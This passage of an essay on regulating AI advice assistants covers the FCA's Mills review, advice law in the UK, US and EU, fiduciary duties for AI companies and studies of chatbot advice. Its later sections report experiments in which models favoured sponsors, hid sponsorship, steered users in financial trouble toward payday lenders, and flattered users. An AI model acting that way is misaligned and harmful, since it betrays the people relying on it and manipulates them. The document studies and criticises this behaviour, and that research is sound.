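- expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess models independently
- set standards for AI agents that act for customers, including proof of identity and of what the customer has authorized
- use AI in the FCA's own supervision, with people keeping the decisions
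- develop a free, trusted AI service to help people understand and manage money

Mills thinks the existing framework is sound and that firms need to know how it applies. Much of it binds only firms already inside the regulatory perimeter, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for customers. The first recommendation therefore matters more than the others for conversational assistants.

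### What the FCA has done since

Before Mills reported, the FCA was already under pressure to act. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that regulators were doing too little about AI and set deadlines for the end of 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA has maintained that it can rely on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI.

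The FCA's main response came on October 19 in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), she said the FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. It would develop a framework for AI agents with industry and AI companies, and it wanted reports of major incidents to include serious AI failures and near misses. The FCA also published examples of good and poor practice, which add no new requirements.

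Rusu asked AI companies to provide "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the financial information and advice their general chatbots give, but she set no deadline. The FCA confirmed that it considers general chatbots outside its remit, while a tool built to give financial advice would probably fall within it. So whether a company needs a license to give Helen the same answer can depend on what else its product does.

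Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not push for new legislation on AI. This fits Mills's remark that guidance alone could provide early clarity. It fits less well with his longer-term advice, because the FCA can't acquire new powers over technology companies unless the government and Parliament grant them. On Mills's timetable, the review of the perimeter should be finished by early January 2027.

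The FCA's research suggests that disclaimers have a common misconception to correct. On July 24 it surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, and 44% wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated. More than three million people in the UK use AI for financial planning, according to *Millions turn to AI for financial advice despite FCA warnings* (Abdi, 2026). *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that Rusu acknowledged the technology can blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity.

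Disclaimers are unlikely to be enough. ChatGPT's finance feature already carries one, and labeling advice as AI made no significant difference to people's first judgments in the experiment by Kapadia and colleagues. A more specific warning might do better. Unlike "AI can make mistakes", the warning "If this is wrong, you cannot go to the ombudsman or claim compensation" corrects the mistake that most of Yonder's respondents made. Under ESMA's guidelines, a licensed firm can't disclaim responsibility for suitability, but the disclaimer is currently the main safeguard for people using a chatbot in Britain.

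### The American test

In the US, the Investment Advisers Act covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities, directly or through publications. SEC staff explained in 1987 how they interpret each part of this definition. Advice about securities in general is enough, so "put 70% in stocks" can count even if it names no fund. Compensation can be any economic benefit, including a fee for a wider package of services. Whether someone is in the business depends on factors such as whether they present themselves as an adviser, charge an identifiable amount for advice, or give specific recommendations more than on rare occasions.

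The Act excludes the publisher of any genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an adviser after convictions that included misappropriating a client's money, but he went on publishing investment newsletters, with as many as 19,000 subscribers at one point. The SEC sued to stop him. The Court ruled for Lowe because his newsletters gave every subscriber the same impersonal commentary, were not disguised promotions, and came out on a schedule instead of being timed to move the market. It read the Act as meant to regulate people who give personal advice suited to a client's needs.

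A chatbot's tailored answer to Ruth fails most of this test. The software writes it for her alone, when she asks, using her age, savings and debts. The Court was concerned with whether the advice was personal, and this advice is, even if the company offers every user the same software and knows none of them. Paid placement would weaken the company's position further, since the commentary would no longer be disinterested.

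OpenAI's better defense is that it is not in the business of advising about securities, since people ask ChatGPT about all kinds of things and most of its users pay nothing. That defense became weaker in May, when OpenAI launched a dedicated finance feature for paying subscribers.

The majority in *Lowe* did not need to decide whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits the licensing of advisers, but three other justices thought it did. They would have protected impersonal newsletters but let the government license someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment for her. A chatbot with access to Ruth's accounts is closer to that kind of adviser than one that answers a single anonymous question.

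### The European test

Investment advice under EU law means a personal recommendation about one or more transactions in financial instruments. The recommendation must be made to someone as an investor, concern a particular instrument, and either be presented as suitable for that person or take their circumstances into account. A recommendation issued only to the public does not count. The UK took its definition of a personal recommendation from these rules when it was an EU member.

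"You're 52 and your husband's pension covers the bills, so buy this fund" meets every condition. A disclaimer that the fund might not suit Helen wouldn't obviously change that, because the recommendation would still rest on her circumstances. But the law also exempts people who give investment advice in the course of other professional work and don't charge specifically for it. That exemption suits an accountant who mentions a fund while preparing a client's taxes, but an AI company with a flat subscription could try to use it too.

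| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put 70% in shares" | Generally unregulated | Can count as advice | Not a personal recommendation |
| "Given your age, buy this fund" | Fits the wording, but the FCA treats general chatbots as outside | Fits the wording | A personal recommendation |
| Chatbot company's best defense | Not advising by way of business | Not in the advice business | Advice incidental to another activity |

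A tailored answer that names a fund looks like advice under all three definitions. The company's defenses depend on facts about the company and its business model, which Helen and Ruth can't see from the answer and have no reason to think about.

### Licensing assistants and the advice gap

The case for regulating the assistants starts with accountability. The SEC could examine Schwab's records and order it to pay because Schwab was a registered adviser. The FCA has no comparable power over a chatbot company whose product favors funds that pay for placement. Helen couldn't detect this bias herself, and she would have no ombudsman to investigate for her.

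Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade association for wealth managers and advisers, said the regulatory perimeter should keep a "level playing field" as it evolves, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. PIMFA's members have an obvious interest in this, but the argument is reasonable. M1 Advisor registered in the US and accepted a fiduciary duty to its clients, while a general chatbot can give similar answers without one. If the unlicensed route stays cheaper, fewer firms will choose to be licensed.

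Regulators could also make competition fairer by relaxing the rules for licensed firms. Mills suggests that once the risk of errors is lower, the FCA may adjust targeted support so that firms can use AI to tailor it more closely to each customer. Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reported that wealth and advice firms particularly welcomed the parts of his review about cheaper advice.

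The objection to a strict line is that most people have nobody else to ask. A company that had to get authorization before its chatbot could discuss funds might find it easier to make the chatbot refuse. This is plausible because British banks and pension providers were so wary of straying into regulated advice that they often told customers very little, which is largely why the FCA created targeted support. The harm from telling customers too little doesn't show up in complaints. According to FCA figures in the review, 61% of people with at least £10,000 to invest keep three-quarters or more of it in cash.

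Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a company that sells behavioral tools to wealth managers, told International Adviser that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" will not close the gap, because AI only helps if it is built around an understanding of the client. That is a fair warning about quality, but someone who currently gets no advice may still gain from an imperfect answer. Whether she does depends on how often the answers are bad and how much damage the bad ones do. Suppose a good answer is worth G to the person who follows it, a bad one costs her B, and a share p of answers are bad. Refusing to answer is better for people on average only if

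p × B > (1 − p) × G, or p > G ÷ (G + B)

If a good answer to Helen is worth £1,000 and a bad one costs £1,000, refusing is better only when more than half of the answers are bad. That threshold falls to 9% if a bad answer costs £10,000, and to 1% if it costs £100,000.

These amounts are invented, but they illustrate why the line might be drawn by how much a wrong answer could cost. The UK already does this for pensions that promise a guaranteed income. Anyone who wants to give up one worth more than £30,000, usually to move the money into investments, must first take regulated advice. The decision is irreversible, and a mistake can cost a large part of someone's retirement income. The case for refusing to answer is much weaker for Helen's £18,000 switch between funds in a personal pension, which she can reverse next week.

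The calculation also assumes that the only choices are an unregulated answer and no answer. A licensed assistant might give fewer bad answers, and a narrow rule under the Designated Activities Regime might require companies to keep records and disclose conflicts of interest without leading them to withdraw. A researcher could test whether companies would withdraw by putting Helen's question to the same assistant in countries with different rules and counting how often it declines to name a fund.

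Mills's seventh recommendation, a free public service perhaps run by the body behind Pension Wise, is partly meant to guard against that outcome. Everyone could use it, whether or not commercial assistants refused. As he describes it, the service would offer information, guidance and support, so Helen could learn how shares and bonds differ but would have to go elsewhere to be told which fund to buy.

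## Proposals to give AI assistants professional duties in finance, medicine and law

The FCA and the SEC decide whether a company owes its users professional duties mainly by looking at the company's business. Some lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists would instead look at the relationship between the user and the assistant. They argue that if people rely on an assistant much as they rely on a doctor, a lawyer or a financial adviser, the company behind it should owe them similar loyalty and care.

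### From data companies to AI assistants

Balkin, a law professor at Yale, set out an early version of these proposals in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He defined an information fiduciary as someone whose relationship with another person creates special duties about that person's information. His reasoning rested partly on free speech law. A state can punish a lawyer for revealing a client's secrets, even though revealing them is speech, because the lawyer accepted a position of trust. Balkin argued that companies like Facebook and Google invite similar trust, so Congress could restrict what they do with people's data without violating the First Amendment. He proposed duties lighter than a doctor's, under which the companies could still sell advertising but couldn't win people's trust and then use their data against them. In 2018, senators included duties of this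 kind in the Data Care Act, which Congress never passed.

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and Surden, 2020) calls a system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes them transparent, and puts users' interests first. It considers ways to achieve this, from market pressure to strict regulation. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Benthall and Shekman propose that designers first understand the setting, then identify whom the system serves and what is in those people's interest, and only then build in loyalty and care. Wealthfront could follow these steps easily because it does one job for one kind of client. The company behind a general assistant would struggle at the first step, since the setting changes with every question.

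Two papers start from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as real estate agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping assistant whose system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, favors certain sellers. The user gets what she asked for but pays more than she had to. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes such an assistant as helpful but disloyal, and mentions an AI shopping service that takes a 20% commission on sales.

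In May 2026, Erickson (2026) argued in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational agents should meet a fiduciary standard because they handle such private matters. The most detailed proposal came in August. Lange (2026), a philosopher in Munich, argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the duties belong to the company that controls the assistant, since it chooses the training, the memory and the updates. He derives four duties:

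| Duty | What Lange asks of the company |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Separate the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who decide how the assistant treats users, and let outsiders review its training |
| Care | Monitor use across many people for harms that build up too slowly for one user to notice |
| Candor | Give notice of important changes, with reasons |
| Good faith | Revise the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship users have invested in |

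Betterment would have failed the test of candor when it changed how often its software looked for tax losses and didn't tell clients.

### The argument and the objections to it

The proposals differ in detail but share most of this argument:

1. Users depend on the assistant's judgment in matters that are important to them.
2. They can't check its advice or see what shaped it.
3. They reveal private facts to get the advice.
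4. Whoever holds that position owes the other person loyalty and care.
5. Engineers and regulators can specify those duties for software.

If all of this is true, the companies that run assistants owe their users loyalty and care. Each step is open to challenge.

In the US, a human planner paid for a single financial plan is a fiduciary, even though the client makes her own decisions. People who ask an assistant for advice also decide for themselves, which seems to weaken the claim that they depend on it, but a client's freedom to decide doesn't remove the planner's duty. Lange adds that dependence grows as people return to an assistant for months and tell it more about themselves.

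Lange's duties apply only to extended relationships, so they may not cover a stranger who asks one question about moving an $80,000 pension. The 1975 US test for retirement advice has the same gap.

Whether users can check the advice depends on the question. Anyone can look up the price of a flight in a minute, but an investor would need centuries of statements to detect a small yearly loss from her own returns. She can ask a second chatbot, but it may have learned the same mistakes, and both may leave out the best option. So the claim that users can't check the advice holds much better for pensions and diagnoses than for shopping.

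Data-protection laws only partly protect people who reveal private facts to an AI assistant. They mostly control who may collect and share information, and do less to stop a company from using what a customer has just told it about her debts to sell her a loan. Balkin wanted a duty of loyalty for that kind of case.

The best-known criticism, Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), points out that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. Unlike a doctor, who is paid to treat patients, a company like Facebook makes money by selling access to its users, so a strict duty of loyalty to them would conflict with its business. LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* quotes Khan and Pozen's conclusion that the proposal could cure "at most a small fraction of the problems" with online platforms. Khan and Pozen also fear that legislators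 would adopt the flattering label and give up on stronger rules.

Andrew Tuch, a law professor, replied to Khan and Pozen in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020), on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. He argues that directors must ensure a company obeys the law even when breaking it would be more profitable, so a legal duty to users limits what they may do for shareholders. Examples from finance support him. Wealthfront has shareholders and still owes Ruth a fiduciary duty, and Schwab's duty to its shareholders didn't excuse what it told its clients. But Schwab could have charged an ordinary fee instead. A company that earns all its money from advertising can't switch as easily, so Khan and Pozen's objection still mostly holds there. The law professor Tamara Piety also complains, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, that supporters are vague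 about how a company would reconcile its duties to users and shareholders.

Lange tries to avoid the objection by narrowing the claim. His duties cover assistants that people use over a long period, not every digital platform, and he offers them as a complement to regulation and competition policy. He also relies less on disclosure. Under his proposal, a company must eliminate a conflict if it can, neutralize it so that it doesn't affect users if it can't, and stop the activity if neither is possible. This is stricter than the SEC's current standard, which usually lets an adviser keep a conflict that the client has accepted.

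"Best interest" is also hard to define for an assistant that answers questions on any subject. Ruth may ask about a loan, a rash and her marriage in the same evening, and reasonable people disagree about what would be good for her in at least one of those. Loyalty can do without a full answer, because it only forbids the company's own interest from tipping the advice. A tester could ask the same question many times, change only who pays, and calculate

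loyalty gap = share of answers that recommend a product when it pays the company − share when it doesn't

A loyal assistant scores zero, however it rates the product. Care is harder to define in general terms, because someone has to specify what counts as competent advice about, for example, rashes. The SEC fits the duty to the job the adviser has agreed to do, which might work here if companies accepted a different standard for each subject. This approach would help less when a user's interests conflict with someone else's. *AI Agents and the Law* makes one exception to loyalty, for illegal actions, and Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

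### Medical advice: good answers that didn't reach people

Medicine provides the best test so far of what competent advice to an ordinary person means. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave them short medical scenarios to handle as if they had come up at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person ought to consider.

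Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth could use whatever they normally would, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
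|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

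Some of the loss of accuracy came from what people typed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. More was lost when participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned about 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. The conditions that participants finally listed were right only 39% of the time, so they had barely managed to separate the good suggestions from the bad. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

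Exam scores did not predict this. The models usually passed when tested on standard medical benchmark questions about the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% where real users working with them succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results predicted the real ones only weakly. The results for simulated savers who followed GPT-5.2's financial advice for a lifetime therefore call for caution, since real savers might describe their finances less well and act on the wrong part of the reply.

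The three models date from 2024, and the participants weren't ill. Newer models know more medicine, but a lack of medical knowledge wasn't the main problem, so a licensing exam for chatbots would test what the models already did well. An adviser with a duty of care must find out what it needs to know, and a single clarifying question made a large difference in the audit of risk questionnaires.

### Personal advice: how many people follow it

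Participants in the medical study often failed to use what the chatbot told them. But *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that most people said they had acted on the advice. In the study, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth talked about hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether GPT-4o had extra safety instructions, whether it gave concrete suggestions, and whether it could see personal details such as the participant's survey answers.

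Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The hobby group's answers suggest that people say yes to this question rather easily, and nobody checked what they had done. The 16-point difference between the groups is therefore more informative than the 75.6% figure alone.

People didn't become much warier when more was at stake. Among those with the most serious problems, 62% still reported following the advice, and the rate stayed above 60% for advice with large or hard-to-reverse consequences. Giving the assistant access to personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. That increase is small, but the assistant had few details compared with what it could gather over a year.

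The advice didn't make people feel better in the long run. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.09% of the messages and would otherwise have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants. Luettgau and colleagues caution that one brief conversation is weak evidence about vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot for months.

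The study supports the claim that people depend on assistants, though it doesn't show that the advice was bad. People may also judge the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. But persuasive advice can still be poor. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports a study in *Science* which found that chatbots tended to go along with users even when the users described harmful or illegal behavior. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it had flattered them, though only in an exploratory analysis.

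A company can end up with a flattering assistant without wanting one, partly because the human raters who help train AI models reward agreement. Lange regards this as a failure of care at first, but as a breach of loyalty once the company knows about the problem and leaves it alone because a franker assistant would lose users.

### Licensing laws and company policies

US states have started to legislate, mostly on mental health. A 2025 Illinois law forbids offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. Nevada bars companies from offering AI designed to provide mental health care and from claiming that their AI can provide it. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from using titles or phrases that imply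 a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

Whether these laws apply depends heavily on how a company describes its product. Illinois exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A general assistant that says it isn't a therapist, and then spends an hour discussing Ruth's marriage with her, may fall outside all three laws. Users of general chatbots in Britain have a similar problem with financial advice.

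Utah instead allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and to label any advertising. It also bars companies from using what a person types to choose which ads she sees. Of these four laws, only Utah's deals directly with a conflict of interest.

States forbid people to practice law without a license. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Like the SEC's robo-advisor cases, this one was about whether a company did what it claimed, and it didn't establish what duties a legal chatbot has to its users.

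OpenAI and Anthropic have their own rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit automating high-stakes decisions about credit, law or medicine without human review. They also prohibit tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. When the October 2025 version came out, some news reports said that ChatGPT would stop giving medical and legal advice, and OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's behavior hadn't changed. If a business uses Claude to give consumers recommendations in areas such as law, health care and finance, Anthropic's 2025 policy requires the business to have a qualified professional review them.

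Both policies bind the customer. A clinic that breaks OpenAI's rules can lose its account, but the rules don't give a patient any claim against OpenAI. OpenAI can also change the rules at any time.

### Ruth asks which loan to take

Advertising makes the question of loyalty urgent. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads for Americans on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month plans. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), the company promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the answers. The announcement also ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics". In April, OpenAI ended its default block on ads next to medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). A spokesperson told Marketing Brew that the company wasn't widely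 including ads in such conversations.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August and help pay for the free plan. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on November 20, allow approved American advertisers to promote credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. OpenAI says it doesn't place ads in conversations that reveal serious financial hardship.

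Suppose Ruth asks an assistant which loan she should take to pay off her $6,000 credit-card debt at 24% annual interest. She has $10,000 in savings. One lender charges 18% and pays the company behind the assistant $150 for each borrower. A credit union charges 11% and pays the company nothing. Both loans run for three years.

| What Ruth does | Interest she pays | What the company earns |
|---|---|---|
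| Keeps the card and pays $217 a month | About $2,800 | $0 |
| Takes the sponsored loan | About $1,810 | $150 |
| Takes the credit union's loan | About $1,070 | $0 |
| Pays off the card from her savings | $0 | $0 |

If the assistant recommends the sponsored loan, Ruth ends up about $1,000 better off than if she had done nothing. A study that compared users with non-users would count this as a success. The recommendation would still be disloyal if the commission had influenced it, because Ruth would pay $740 more than at the credit union. Lange goes further and holds that a conflict of interest breaches the duty even when nobody loses money. He compares it to a trustee investing a trust's money in a venture she profits from, which is wrong even if the venture succeeds.

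The company could disclose the commission. But the experiment with the jar of coins found that people discount conflicted advice too little, and Ruth would learn nothing about the credit union from a disclosure about one lender. The company could instead charge every lender the same $150. That would remove the incentive to steer her toward a particular loan, but not the incentive to recommend a loan over using her savings. Unless Ruth needs her savings for something else, using them is her best option, and it earns the company no commission.

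OpenAI's current design avoids much of this. The system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). ChatGPT could therefore tell Ruth to use her savings while a lender's ad appears on the same screen, much as a newspaper can print a critical article next to an ad. This protects users as long as revenue doesn't influence how OpenAI trains the model that writes the replies. Lange thinks companies will find this separation hard to maintain, because they optimize the model for something close to the engagement that earns them money.

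The ads still depend on what Ruth types. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the current conversation, not past chats or memories. Utah forbids mental health chatbots from choosing ads this way. OpenAI bars ads for debt settlement and debt assistance, probably because those businesses attract frauds. So a company can advertise another loan to Ruth, but a service that would help her manage her debts probably can't advertise to her.

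Commissions would tempt a company much more than ads do now. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so $1 billion a year in ad revenue comes to roughly a dollar per person. One $150 commission would equal about 150 years of ad revenue from an average user. Under Lange's rule, a company that couldn't keep such payments from affecting its advice would have to stop taking them. It could refuse payments for loans and still sell ads for hotels.

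### What models do when a sponsor pays

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when a company puts its sponsors into an assistant's instructions. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that encouraged but didn't order them to favor certain airlines, chosen at random. When the user could choose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at roughly half the price, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half of the time.

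In another test, the user asked for a particular flight that wasn't sponsored, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up the sponsored alternative and said that it was sponsored. They also had people in serious financial trouble ask for advice. This time the instructions told the model to promote well-known payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, if doing so was necessary for the user's benefit. Results for four of the leading models were:

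| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight without saying it was sponsored | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | About 37% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | About 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

The second column counts only conversations in which the model mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude did best on the other two tests and worst on this one. Avoiding harmful products and disclosing sponsors seem to be separate behaviors, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

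Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth to find out which of them the models responded to. They fitted this formula to the results:

chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α + β × (c − s) ÷ w + γ × r × s)

Here *c* and *s* are the prices of the cheap and the sponsored flight, *w* is the user's wealth, *r* is the commission rate, and σ turns any number into a probability. β measures how much the model responds to the user's cost, and γ how much it responds to the company's commission. α is its tendency to favor the sponsor regardless of either. Most models had a high α and responded to the user's wealth, but the effect of the commission was less consistent. Capping commissions would probably not help much, because most of the effect of the instruction to favor a sponsor did not depend on how much the sponsor paid.

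On average, the models recommended the sponsored option 64% of the time to people who seemed well off and 49% of the time to people who seemed poor. A few models, however, were more likely to bring up sponsored flights that nobody had asked about when the person seemed poor. An assistant that guesses a user's means from their job could give them a worse deal than their neighbor without either of them knowing.

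Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), a group in Germany, repeated the experiments in *Just Ask for a Table* on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to the person in financial trouble in all 200 trials, and the others did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply containing certain keywords as a promotion, so a warning against payday loans would also have counted, but when they read 30 replies they judged such errors to be rare.

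They also found a simple defense for shoppers. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 1% of the time, down from 47%, and the OpenAI models never did. Ruth could ask for a table of loans, which would help her choose between the sponsored lender and the credit union if the assistant knew about both. But she would have to think of asking, and she wouldn't learn from a table of loans that she should use her savings. Maier and colleagues don't expect comparison shopping to solve the problem of harmful products either.

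The experiments by Wu and colleagues are closer to what happens when a travel site or a lender builds its own assistant on another company's model. They don't describe how OpenAI now runs ads in ChatGPT, and the companies have since replaced the models tested. But OpenAI is moving toward a similar arrangement. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks an ad talk to an agent that the advertiser sponsors, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A borrower who asks ChatGPT for advice could then end up talking to a lender's sales agent.

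The simplest remedy would be to instruct the model to act only in the customer's interest. When Wu and colleagues tried this, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. Telling chatbots that they were fiduciaries had not made their investment advice more consistent either. To prove its assistant's loyalty, a company would have to compare the assistant's recommendations with and without the sponsor's money.
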